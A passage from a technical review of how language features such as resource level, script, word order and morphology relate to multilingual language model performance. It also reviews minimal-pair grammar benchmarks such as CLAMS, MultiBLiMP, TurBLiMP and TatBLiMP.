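The table leaves out everything that the features already predict, so the 1.5% for language is only the part of the general language effect that they don't predict. It doesn't show that language hardly matters.

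On understanding tasks, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Differences between models account for a large share of the variation in scores partly because of which seven models were chosen. Their mean understanding scores run from 0.35 to 0.74, and models of similar strength would have produced a smaller share. On reasoning tasks, the interaction between benchmark and model accounts for the largest share, so a single "multilingual reasoning" average combines abilities that are not closely correlated across models.

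The interaction between model and language amounts to about 5 points in both cases. Uppadhyay and colleagues suspect that it comes from undisclosed differences in training data. Whatever the cause, a developer can't tell from a language's features or general difficulty how well a particular model will handle it.

### Internal similarity to English

The strongest predictor in the third regression is how similarly a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text, are arranged for English sentences and for their translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues took the activations from each model's middle layer and averaged them over each sentence. Similarity is high if two sentences with similar activations in English also have similar activations in, say, Tamil.

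An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity is associated with a score 6.5 points higher in understanding (90% interval 5.1 to 7.9) and 9.4 points higher in reasoning (7.4 to 11.6). The paper's discussion wrongly includes it among the features that explain 79% and 92% of the language gap. Both figures come from the second regression, which does not include this similarity.

Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the gap by increasing similarity to English, for example by training a model to represent translations alike. But similarity could result from good training in a language without causing good scores. A model trained on a lot of Tamil will probably represent Tamil well, with activations that resemble those for English, and also answer Tamil questions well. Forcing the activations to match would then do little to improve the answers.

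The coefficients for resource level fit this reading. An increase of one standard deviation in resource level is associated with a gain of 3.8 points in understanding and 5.7 in reasoning when the regression omits similarity, but only 2.2 and 3.7 when it includes it. Some of the effect of data evidently comes through similarity. By holding similarity constant, the regression compares languages that a model already represents about equally well, which hides part of the harm that scarce data or a poor tokenizer may have done. The paper acknowledges that its results are correlations and that only controlled training could establish causes.

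### Why fertility matters for some models and not others

The third regression estimates an average effect of fertility and lets each model deviate from it. In reasoning, the average effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in fertility is −5.1 points, with a 90% interval from −11.2 to 0.7. The effects in individual models have a standard deviation of 5.8 points around this average. A model whose effect is one standard deviation below the average would lose about 11 points, and a model whose effect is one standard deviation above it would lose nothing. A regression with only the average effect would omit this variation and could lead a reader to dismiss fertility, because the interval just includes zero.

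Uppadhyay and colleagues write that opposing effects cancel out. Their numbers suggest a slightly different pattern, in which high fertility hurts most models and leaves a few unharmed. The average effect is uncertain because the sample has only seven models, with at most five different tokenizers. On understanding tasks, the effect is smaller and varies much less. Uppadhyay and colleagues think that multiple-choice knowledge questions depend less on tokenization than written-out reasoning does.

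### Features that overlap

The 79% and 92% apply to all the language features together. Most of the features' individual effects could be zero. In the third regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in syntactic distance from English changes the expected score by −1.2 points in understanding (90% interval −4.5 to 2.0) and by +2.5 points in reasoning (−1.5 to 7.0). Syntactic distance tends to vary with family, script and resource level, so a regression can show that these features jointly predict the scores but not which of them are responsible.

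Script and family make this worse because they have many categories. The paper's glossary lists about 18 scripts and 19 families in the understanding tests, although an appendix groups them into 7 and 8. With the finer grouping, the second regression uses 39 coefficients to describe 63 languages. If a script has only one language, the regression attributes anything unusual about that language to its script, the same problem as with Swahili's group of one.

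Uppadhyay and colleagues found an extreme case in a third set of tests, which covered translation and summarization in 12 languages of India and its neighbours. Nine of the ten scripts had only one language each. Adding the features should have lowered the standard deviation among languages, but it rose from 1.4 points to 30.4. They left this result out of their main analysis.

The predictors do not include morphological type or word order as such. Syntactic distance combines word order with other properties, such as case marking, and measures only how far a language is from English. An SOV language with simple morphology and an SVO language with rich morphology could be equally distant. DEPART therefore provides almost no evidence about how much of the language gap is due to morphology or word order, though it does support the claim that known features predict most of the gap.

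### Predictions for languages outside the sample

A regression with many coefficients can fit its own data well and still fail on new languages, so a better test is to leave out a language and predict its scores. As a check on DEPART, Uppadhyay and colleagues trained a separate predictor based on decision trees, whose predictions came within about 4 points of the actual scores in understanding and 7 in reasoning. But they left out a language from only one benchmark at a time, so the predictor could still use that language's scores on the others.

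In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) left out languages completely. Their benchmark has 100 templates for school-level math word problems in 15 languages. They generated 20 problems from each template by varying names and numbers, and tested 35 open-weight models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then used a mixed-effects model to estimate the effects of model size, reasoning, resource level, typological distance from English and fertility.

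Predictions of an unseen language's average difficulty had an error of 3.2 percentage points, 63% smaller than the error from guessing the average. Predictions of a particular model's score in an unseen language had an error of 6.0 points. The division of variance resembles that in DEPART. Language features explained 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance between combinations of model and language. For example, they missed the low English score of Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with an unusually multilingual training set. It solved 23% of the English problems, when a model of its size would be expected to solve 75%. Testing a model on 10 of the 100 templates in the target language reduced the error for that model to 4.2 points.

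Resource level had the largest effect of any language feature. For a model that solves half the problems, one standard deviation more web text (about seven times as many pages) raises the expected share to 68%, while one standard deviation more typological distance lowers it to 44%. Larger models and models with reasoning showed smaller gaps between languages with a lot of data and those with little, but model size did not measurably change the effect of typological distance. If that holds for larger systems, scaling alone will raise scores more for languages with little data than for languages structurally different from English.

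But distance has a correlation of 0.8 with fertility. To separate their effects, Enevoldsen and colleagues included only relative fertility, which records whether a model splits a language into more tokens than other models do. It had no clear effect. The distance coefficient therefore still includes any harm that high fertility does across all models, so we can't attribute it to grammar alone. Some of the gap may also come from answer formatting rather than mathematics or grammar. The models followed the format requested in the prompt in 94.5% of German responses but only 77.1% of Marathi ones, and the grading program counted a response as wrong if it couldn't find the answer.

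### Word order and word forms in translation

Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, address the question of structure more directly because they measure word order and morphology separately. They studied the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from Meta, and Tower+ 9B, a general language model with extra training for translation in 22 languages. Both models translated 997 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of parallel texts, from seven source languages into 52 target languages.

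For word order, Hirak and colleagues used head-finality, the share of phrases in which the main word comes last, like the verb in Japanese. For morphology, they used the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words in a stretch of text divided by the total number of words. Languages with rich morphology tend to have high ratios because the same noun or verb turns up in many forms. The regression predicts chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 that mainly counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human one:

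| Feature | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Official support for the target language | not included | 15.2 |
| Amount of web text in the target language | 3.34 | 6.28 |
| Source and target share a script | 5.67 | 10.4 |
| Genealogical distance between source and target | −1.24 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Type/token ratio of the target language | −0.67 (not significant) | −1.97 |
| Head-finality of the target language | −2.58 | −3.14 |

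Both models thus translate worse into head-final languages, even after the regression accounts for data and script. Morphology has a clear effect only in Tower+. Both effects are modest compared with those of data and script. When Hirak and colleagues added the two structural features to the regression, the variance it explained rose from 34% to 40% for NLLB-200 and from 67% to 71% for Tower+. Fertility had no significant effect in either model once the regression included the other features.

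The controls are imperfect, however. Hirak and colleagues had to estimate the amount of training data in each language from a web crawl. A rough estimate removes only part of the effect of data, and the rest can show up in the coefficient of any feature that varies with the amount of data. If developers collected less Turkish and Korean text than the crawl suggests, some of the effect would be wrongly attributed to head-finality. The metric may also penalize morphology directly, because a correct translation with a different suffix shares fewer characters with the reference. In a preliminary analysis of NLLB-200, Hirak and colleagues tried 11 measures of morphology, including the type/token ratio. Only two, both based on how unpredictable a text's words are, correlated significantly with translation quality.

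Translation models usually keep a few candidate translations as they write from left to right, and return the most probable one at the end. In a second experiment, Hirak and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to seven, and NLLB-200 found more probable translations in every language. The gain in probability was larger for head-final languages and for those with high type/token ratios. One possible mechanism is that a narrow search misses good options more often in these languages. But the two features did not predict gains in chrF++, so it is unclear whether a wider search would reduce the gap in quality.

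### The number of languages as the sample size

The regression in the translation study has 364 data points, one for each pair of source and target languages. But head-finality and the type/token ratio have only 52 values each, one per target language. If Korean is difficult for a reason the formula leaves out, all seven Korean scores will be low. Hirak and colleagues used an ordinary linear regression, which would treat those scores as seven independent pieces of evidence. A random effect for the target language would correct for this.

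In the worst case, the seven scores contain no more information than one, and the true standard errors are √7, or about 2.6, times as large as the calculated ones. In both models, the test statistic for head-finality would then fall from more than 5 to about 2, which is roughly the threshold for significance. For the type/token ratio in Tower+, it would fall from 3.5 to 1.3. The evidence for an effect of word order would be borderline, and the effect of morphology would no longer be significant.

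The problem is worse with fewer languages. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 simple questions about who did what to whom in 12 languages. Each model gave 5,040 answers per language. All three scored at least 91% in Spanish but between 51% and 59% in Japanese, while native speakers scored 94% or more in every language. No model did best in English, so Moskvina and colleagues included distance from both Spanish and English in a regression. Closeness to Spanish predicted accuracy better, and the number of speakers mattered much more for languages with non-Latin scripts.

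For GPT-4o, the test statistic of −36 for distance from Spanish is weaker evidence than it looks, because the roughly 60,000 answers behind it cover only 12 languages. The regression estimates five effects from those languages, again without a random effect for language. The finding about non-Latin scripts is based on Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Japanese and Russian. Moskvina and colleagues also chose Spanish as a reference after seeing that models did well in it, so it is less surprising that closeness to Spanish predicts success. Lexical distance usually fitted the data slightly better than grammatical distance, so the advantage may come from shared vocabulary. The scores are a useful warning against treating English as the natural ceiling, but the regression provides little evidence about languages in general.

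### Agreement and conflict between the studies

The studies agree most about resource level. In DEPART, the average score rises from 0.42 for the languages with the fewest resources to 0.70 for those with the most, and the amount of web text in a language strongly predicts scores in both mathematics and translation. Arčon and colleagues found the same ordering when they tested what models know about the structure of languages. Resources predicted accuracy best, followed by typological similarity to English, while language family predicted very little. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test by the language company RWS, had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. It found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of each language's share of a large web crawl. This measure of web share accounts for 74% of the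 variance in quality, although that figure includes the effect of anything that varies with web share, such as script.

The results on script for translation and mathematical problems are not directly comparable because they use different variables. In translation, the variable records whether two languages share a script. Sharing one adds 5.7 to 10.4 points, perhaps because a model can copy names from one language to the other. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added the script of each language to their regression on mathematical problems, it had no measurable effect and barely changed the effect of distance, but 15 languages offer few comparisons. In DEPART, script overlaps too much with language family to estimate its effect separately.

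Hu and colleagues left out interactions because most published results lack the necessary detail, and they thought this reasonable because strong models should be better in most languages. DEPART finds that models deviate by about 5 points in particular languages, which a formula without interactions has to treat as noise. Both studies still treat average performance and evenness across languages as separate. In DEPART's reasoning tests, the larger Qwen model and Sarvam-105B have almost the same mean, 0.647 and 0.648, but the coefficient of variation is 0.29 for Qwen and 0.14 for Sarvam. In the understanding tests, the same Qwen model has both the highest mean and the lowest variation.

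The findings on language structure are the hardest to reconcile. Head-finality predicts translation quality, typological distance has a small effect in mathematics, and syntactic distance has no clear effect in DEPART. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, show why more features may not help. They used 387 features from Grambank and WALS to predict, for 24 languages, how much training in one language improves a model in another. These predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured values, compared with 0.62 for predictions from five non-typological facts, including script, family and the size of each language's Wikipedia. The difference was too small for a sample of this size to confirm. The 25 most important features changed almost completely depending on which language they left out. Because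 the features are so redundant, a high rank for a word-order feature is weak evidence that word order itself matters.

The effect of morphology may depend on the model. A survey, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), argues that apparent gaps from rich morphology often come from how a tokenizer splits words and how developers divide up vocabulary and data. It recommends treating morphology as an interaction rather than a uniform source of difficulty. The varying effects of fertility in DEPART are consistent with this. If the survey is right, a regression with a single coefficient for morphology will average over good and bad tokenizers, and its result will depend on which models are in the sample. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, likewise attribute the contradictory findings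 about morphology to confounders in the experiments.

None of the regressions above includes morphological type as a predictor. Few cover commercial models, partly because researchers need a model's tokenizer to calculate fertility and its activations to calculate similarity to English. DEPART and the mathematics study therefore use only open-weight models. The developers of the strongest commercial systems do not disclose their training data either. A regression on these systems' scores can therefore include properties of languages, but hardly any of the model properties that may determine whether the language properties matter.

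## Grammar tests built from sentence pairs: CLAMS and MultiBLiMP

Scores in translation or mathematics depend on much besides grammar, which is one reason the regressions show so little about language structure. Minimal pairs test grammar more directly. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, where one is grammatical and the other is not, such as "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins" and "The key to the cabinets are next to the coins".

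### Scoring a pair

The model doesn't have to answer anything. Researchers feed it both sentences and compare the probabilities it assigns to them, each of which is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. The model passes if

P(grammatical sentence) > P(ungrammatical sentence)

A model's accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50%. Some studies also report the margin, which is the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. Suppose a model gives *laughs* a probability of 0.002 after "The author" and *laugh* a probability of 0.0005. The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. If the sentences end at the verb, the margin is ln(0.002 / 0.0005), or about 1.4.

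Because the two sentences have nearly the same words and content, factual knowledge helps the model about equally with both. The model also has no instructions to follow or answer format to get wrong, whereas formatting errors may have lowered the Marathi mathematics scores. The method also works on base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been post-trained to act as assistants. It requires the probability of any given sentence, which developers of commercial systems generally don't provide, so almost all results come from open-weight models.

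The best-known collection is *BLiMP* (2019), with 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs that a program generated from templates.

### How CLAMS generates its sentences

Mueller and colleagues wanted comparable pairs in several languages, so they developed a simple notation for templates, called attribute-varying grammars. This one generates forms of the French verb *penser*, "to think":

```
vary: V[]
S[] → je V[1,s]
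V[1,s] → pense
V[2,s] → penses
V[1,p] → pensons
V[2,p] → pensez
```

The line that starts with S is the sentence template, which consists of the pronoun *je* ("I") and a verb in the first person singular. The lines below it list the available verb forms with their person and number. The "vary" line controls which wrong forms the program may put in the verb's place. Its brackets are empty here, which allows any form, so the program produces the correct *je pense* and the incorrect *je penses*, *je pensons* and *je pensez*. With V[1] in that line, it would produce only the first-person forms, *je pense* and *je pensons*. Definitions can't refer to one another in loops, so every grammar generates a finite list.

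Native or fluent speakers with training in linguistics wrote grammars for French, German, Hebrew and Russian, modelled on an existing English test. They kept seven constructions that all five languages share. They dropped reflexive pronouns, for example, because French and German use the same third-person form for singular and plural.

### Agreement in five languages

Mueller and colleagues first tested their single-language Wikipedia models, all trained on equal amounts of text. These are LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. The table gives the mean accuracy of five training runs, with the correct verb form first in each example:

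| Construction | English example | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs/laugh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Short coordination | The senator smiles and laughs/laugh | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Long coordination | The manager writes in a journal every day and likes/like … | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
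| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile/smiles | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Within an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
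| Average | | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The models nearly always got simple agreement right. The hardest sentences put one subject and verb between another subject and its verb, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims", and only the German models did much better than guessing on them.

English has the lowest average and the least morphology of the five languages. Mueller and colleagues had expected something like this, because affixes can show which noun is the subject. In the Russian test sentence *Rezhissyory pered agentami malenkie*, "The directors in front of the agents are small", the ending *-ami* marks *agentami* as the object of the preposition, so it can't be the subject. In the English sentence "The farmer near the parents smiles", *parents* has no ending that rules it out as the subject.

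Morphological complexity here is the average of 27 or 28 WALS features, each scaled from 0 to 1. English, French, Russian and Hebrew rank in the same order on complexity and accuracy, a rank correlation of 1.0. German has the highest accuracy but much lower complexity than Russian and Hebrew, and including it reduces the correlation to 0.4. If the five languages were ordered at random, the correlation would be at least that high about a quarter of the time.

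The result also depends on capitalization. The test sentences originally began with lowercase letters. When Mueller and colleagues capitalized them, average accuracy rose by 6 points in English and 7 in French but hardly changed in German and Russian, and the correlation fell to 0.2. A capitalized *The* occurs almost only at the start of a sentence, so it signals that the next noun is probably the subject. English and French models apparently used this cue to compensate for missing affixes. These correlations are therefore weak support for the plausible idea that affixes help.

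### The opposite result in multilingual BERT

Multilingual BERT's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.9 with complexity. Its accuracy on the five constructions with scores in every language averaged 0.93 in English, 0.91 in German, 0.80 in French and 0.68 in both Hebrew and Russian.

The two results are compatible because an affix helps only if the model has learned what it means, which takes enough examples and a vocabulary that represents the affix consistently. The LSTMs had a separate vocabulary and the same amount of text for each language. Multilingual BERT had a shared vocabulary and unequal training data, so it may have split many Russian words into uninformative pieces and seen too few examples of each. Mueller and colleagues add that splitting works especially badly for Hebrew, where the pattern of the word, rather than its ending, carries much of the grammar.

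Another of their experiments suggests that sharing a model between languages in itself lowers accuracy. They trained an LSTM on all five languages together, with five times as much text in total and the combined vocabularies. It was 3 points less accurate than the separate models in English, 5 in French, 7 in Hebrew and 9 in German and Russian. But its settings came from a model for a single language, so a larger network might have lost less accuracy.

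The BERT results are incomplete. Mueller and colleagues masked the verb and compared the scores of its two forms, but they had to skip verbs missing from the vocabulary. As a result, Russian has no score for long coordination, and only English has one for verbs within object relative clauses. BERT also had cues that the LSTMs lacked, because it reads the words after the gap. In "The farmers that the lawyer likes smile", the full stop after *smile* suggests that the missing verb belongs to *farmers*. Latin script doesn't guarantee good results, since French scored only 0.57 for agreement across both prepositional phrases and subject relative clauses, below Hebrew.

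CLAMS is even less informative about word order, because the subject comes before its verb in all seven constructions in every language. Four of the five languages are Indo-European, and the fifth, Modern Hebrew, has syntax with European influences.

### Agreement in 101 languages

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0* by automatically altering real sentences, since writing grammars by hand for a hundred languages would be very slow. They first searched Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks in 168 languages, for subjects and the verbs or participles that belong to them.

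The next step was to check that a mismatch would really be an error. In Turkish, both *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* (plural verb) and *Oğlanlar yürüyor* (singular verb) correctly express "The boys are walking", and the singular is more common. A pair built from them would penalize a model for being right. Jumelet and colleagues therefore calculated how often a verb matches its subject:

P(verb is plural | subject is plural, word order)

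When the subject comes first, the probability of agreement is 0.989 in Dutch and 0.161 in Turkish. MultiBLiMP discarded a type of agreement if this probability was significantly below 0.9, and kept it if the probability was above 0.9 or there was too little data to tell. It kept the Turkish pairs with singular subjects because a plural verb is wrong in those sentences.

To create the ungrammatical sentence, the program looked up a different form of the same word, mostly in UniMorph, a database of inflected forms. For "The boy walks", it found the plural *walk* and produced "The boy walk". The researchers then kept at most 100 pairs of each kind, favouring rarer word forms and sentence patterns, which reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321. The remaining pairs test agreement in number, person and gender. Subject-verb number agreement is the most widespread, with pairs in 90 of the 101 languages.

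### Model size, training text and post-training

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models, including base and post-trained versions. They grouped languages by their share of a large web crawl, with the least frequent 60% in the low-resource group and the most frequent 10% in the high-resource group. The table shows the percentage of correct pairs for some of the larger models:

| Model | All | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource | English |
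|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, base | 90.2 | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Gemma3-27B, base | 90.2 | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma3-27B, post-trained | 85.8 | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B, base | 85.8 | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 99.4 |
| OLMo2-32B, base | 82.7 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 |

OLMo2-32B has the best English score in the table but the worst overall score, so doing well on English grammar doesn't mean a model will do well in other languages. Larger models generally did better. The overall score rose from 86.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 to 90.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version, with a significant gain in 48 languages and no significant loss in any.

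Post-training lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average, after accounting for model size and family. Jumelet and colleagues interpret this as a loss of grammatical ability, in line with earlier findings that English-heavy instruction training makes models less fluent in other languages. The test method may also explain part of the drop. Post-trained models are tuned on conversations, so the probability they assign to an isolated sentence may be a poorer measure of their grammatical ability. However, putting the test sentences into a chat format did not improve the Gemma models' results.

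Models were also more likely to choose the wrong sentence when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more tokens than the incorrect one. This could disadvantage languages with long chains of affixes if their correct forms are more often the longer ones. Distance between subject and verb did not reduce the margin, but a noun between them did if its number, person or gender did not match the subject's.

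Margins were largest for person agreement. Jumelet and colleagues suggest this is because a first- or second-person subject is usually one of a few pronouns, whereas a model has to learn number and gender for thousands of nouns.

### The same results by language, script and family

The 90.2 in the table weights each language by its number of sentence pairs, since applying those weights to Gemma's published per-language scores reproduces it. Old Russian, with 4,615 pairs, therefore counts about 500 times as much as Tupinambá, a Brazilian language that has nine. With every language weighted equally, Gemma averages 83.2 and Llama 83.6, about seven points less.

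Equal weighting has the opposite problem, because 24 languages have fewer than 100 pairs and their scores are noisy. Without those languages, Gemma's language average is 87.5. Some of the low scores may not measure grammar. Both models chose the wrong sentence in eight of the nine Tupinambá pairs, which would rarely happen by guessing. The wrong forms may have been shorter, or the pairs may have been faulty.

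The per-language scores also allow a comparison by script. Jumelet and colleagues included Goldfish, a series of small models that each learned a single language from at most a gigabyte of text. They cover 70 of the 101 languages:

| Script in the test | Languages | Gemma3-27B | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 41 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| Other | 29 | 89.6 | 92.1 |

Gemma scores 2.7 points lower in the non-Latin group, and the Goldfish models show almost the same gap. A Goldfish model doesn't share its vocabulary with other languages, so competition from Latin script can't explain their gap. Scarce text is a more likely reason, since the non-Latin group includes small languages of Russia such as Erzya and Moksha. In Greek, Hindi, Bulgarian and Russian, Gemma scores between 98.5 and 99.5, about the same as in English. It scores lower in Hebrew, at 90.7, but the Hebrew Goldfish model reaches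 only 85.9, so competition from other languages is probably not the main reason for Gemma's lower Hebrew score either.

The Uralic languages, which are related and mostly agglutinative, show the effect of resources. Gemma averages 97.0 in Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian but only 65.5 in the nine other Uralic languages. In Northern Sámi, one of the nine, Gemma scores 72.5, while the much smaller Goldfish model scores 96.9. The grammar is evidently learnable from a modest amount of text, so Gemma probably was trained on too little Northern Sámi or learned too little from it. Jumelet and colleagues recommend dedicated regional models for such languages.

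Verb-final order doesn't seem to hinder agreement either. Gemma scores 97 to 99 in Hindi, Persian, Tamil and Turkish. But MultiBLiMP can't show whether isolating languages are easier or harder. Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai are absent because their verbs don't agree with their subjects. Most of the languages that remain are Indo-European.

### Controlling word frequency

A model may pass a pair because its words were common in the training data, or fail because they were rare. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that pairs need to control for word frequency and length, and criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety.

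Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, had to solve this problem to compare small models trained on speech to children with others trained on Wikipedia. CLAMS uses both *is* and *laughs*, but in their English Wikipedia sample *is* occurs 59,143 times and *laughs* 14 times. Some CLAMS words never occur in their training text.

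They therefore built FIT-CLAMS, a version of CLAMS in English, French and German. They took only nouns and verbs that occur in both the children's corpus and Wikipedia, sorted them into ten bands from rare to frequent, and chose one noun and one verb from each band where possible. They did this separately with the word frequencies from each corpus. In each sentence pair, they kept the verb the same and changed the subject, as in "the resident awaits" and "the residents awaits", and compared only the probability of *awaits*. The two sentences then can't differ in how common the verb form is or how many tokens it has.

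The choice of test words made a clear difference. French models trained on speech to children scored 0.78 when the words were chosen by frequency in that speech, but 0.67 when they were chosen by frequency in Wikipedia. The Wikipedia models still did better in all three languages, scoring 0.72 and 0.75 on the two sets in English, 0.86 and 0.88 in French, and 0.83 and 0.82 in German. English again scored lowest, although its models had nearly twice as much training text as the French ones. This fits the idea that richer verb endings help, but three languages, with at most ten nouns and ten verbs in each, are far too few to prove it.

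Memorization is a related problem for tests that use real sentences, because a model may have seen the grammatical sentence during training. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian test with 45 sets of 1,000 pairs, estimates which sentences its models had probably seen and leaves them out.

### Case and word order in Turkish

Tests for a single language can cover more than agreement, as *UrBLiMP* (2025) does for Urdu and *TurBLiMP* (2025) does for Turkish. For *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues wrote the first pairs by hand and made more by replacing words, partly automatically, to reach 1,000 pairs for each of 16 grammatical phenomena. Thirty native speakers rated a sample and clearly preferred the grammatical sentences for every phenomenon.

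Some pairs test grammatical case. The Turkish verb for "trust" takes a dative object, so "I trust my wife's taste" requires *zevkine* (dative), not *zevkini* (accusative). Six of the seven multilingual models (4 to 12 billion parameters) scored 91% or more on these pairs, and Gemma 3 12B reached 99.1%. The multilingual models did much worse on sentences like "Pelin chose the jacket and Cem the trousers", where Turkish can omit the first verb only if both halves have the same order of subject and object. The best of them scored 73.2% on these sentences.

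High scores can be misleading here too. A Goldfish model trained on only 5 megabytes of Turkish scored 100% on passives but 21% on reflexive pronouns. In the passive pairs, the wrong sentence contains an extra phrase ("by the students"). Longer sentences tend to be less probable, so a model can pass just because the correct sentence is shorter. An average over the 16 phenomena includes several where preferring the shorter sentence helps.

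To test word order, Başar and colleagues took 100 sentence pairs that test case, each with one object, and rewrote them in all six orders of subject, object and verb. All six orders are grammatical in Turkish, unlike in English. The researchers report detailed results for two of the best models, the multilingual EuroLLM and BERTurk, a small Turkish model.

| Order | Share in spoken Turkish | EuroLLM | BERTurk |
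|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 48% | 97 | 99 |
| SVO | 25% | 91 | 98 |
| OVS | 13% | 89 | 100 |
| OSV | 8% | 81 | 99 |
| VSO | 6% | 82 | 96 |
| VOS | 0% | 84 | 96 |

EuroLLM loses 16 points between SOV and OSV, although the words and case endings are the same. All 30 raters still rated the correct OSV sentences higher than the incorrect ones. An ordinary Turkish benchmark would show little of this weakness because most of its sentences use the common orders. BERTurk loses almost nothing, so at least some language models can handle flexible word order. Its advantage may come from training only on Turkish or from its BERT-style design, which lets it read the words on both sides of a gap. But it falls to 74% on sentences with two objects in the rare VOS order, compared with 98% for SOV.

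The same pairs in subordinate clauses show that more suffixes don't necessarily make a sentence harder. EuroLLM scored 97.6% on the original one-object pairs. Inside a clause meaning "that I love this song", it scored 89% when the verb had the nominalizing suffix *-DIK* and 82% when the verb kept its ordinary ending. Başar and colleagues count one more morpheme in the *-DIK* structure, but it is much more common in Turkish, so familiarity probably matters more than the number of suffixes.

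### Newer models in Tatar

Tatar is related to Turkish but uses Cyrillic script and has far less text available. *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) adapts 15 of the Turkish phenomena and adds one that isn't in the Turkish test. In Tatar, a noun stays singular after a number, so "five books" is *bish kitap*, literally "five book". The plural *bish kitaplar* is a typical error influenced by Russian or English. A native speaker checked all 1,248 pairs.

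| Model | Training in Tatar | Accuracy | Accuracy per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit-478M | Tatar only | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Goldfish-125M | Tatar only | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Tweety-7B | adapted to Tatar | 0.956 | 0.915 |
| Gemma-4-31B | not officially supported | 0.924 | 0.839 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109B) | not officially supported | 0.889 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-32B | officially supported | 0.811 | 0.708 |
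| gpt-oss-120b | not officially supported | 0.803 | 0.677 |
| mGPT-1.3B | lightly adapted to Tatar | 0.736 | 0.639 |

As in MultiBLiMP, small models trained on one language do better than much larger multilingual ones. Official support for a language is a poor guide to performance, since Qwen3-32B supports Tatar but scores below Gemma and Llama, which don't. OpenAI released no base version of gpt-oss-120b, so its low score may be partly due to post-training.

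The last column uses each sentence's log probability divided by its length in bytes. Saetov and Gaynullin consider this fairer because it removes the advantage of short sentences. It also widens the gap between the Tatar-only and multilingual models. But it can overcorrect. Suppose the correct sentence has a log probability of −40 and 80 bytes, and the wrong one, which contains an extra word, has −44 and 100 bytes. The correct sentence is more probable, but the wrong one has the better score per byte, −0.44 against −0.50. Several of the phenomena add material to the wrong sentence, so the wider gap is hard to interpret.

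### Recognizing an error and using the language

A model can pass every agreement pair and still write poorly, because each pair compares only two options, while a model writing freely chooses each word from its whole vocabulary. In the example with *laughs* and *laugh*, the model passes even though it gives the two forms a combined probability of only 0.0025. Saetov and Gaynullin also distinguish recognizing correct grammar from producing it, and warn that models trained mostly on English may use English sentence structure when writing Tatar.

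A pass also doesn't show that the model understands the sentence or can do anything useful with it. The Faroese Goldfish model gets 99.6% of its MultiBLiMP pairs right, but it is a base model with 125 million parameters and is of little use for answering questions in Faroese. Post-training makes models much more useful but lowers their scores on pairs. Agreement scores are best read as a check for one specific weakness. A low score on enough sound pairs is a reason to worry about the model's ability in that language, but most of the grammar remains untested even when the score is high.

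Tatar vowel harmony is an example of what these tests miss. Tatar suffixes change their vowels to match the word they attach to, so the plural of *kitap* is *kitaplar*, not *kitapler*. Saetov and Gaynullin say that native speakers notice such errors immediately, but their test contains none. It follows the categories of BLiMP and its Turkish adaptation, and its wrong sentences use only real words so that a model can't pass just because a string is unfamiliar. Inflection tasks can cover this part of the grammar because the model has to produce the word form.

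## Tests of inflected word forms: SIGMORPHON tasks and invented words

In an inflection task, a system receives a word's dictionary form, or lemma, together with a set of grammatical features, and has to write the matching word form. Agreement tests only require it to prefer one finished sentence to another. Three items show what the task looks like:

| Language | Lemma | Features | Correct form |
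|---|---|---|---|
| Russian (fusional) | *kniga* "book" | N;ACC;SG | *knigu* |
| Spanish (fusional) | *poner* "to put" | V;SBJV;PRS;2;SG | *pongas* |
| Turkish (agglutinative) | *ev* "house" | N;ABL;PL | *evlerden* |

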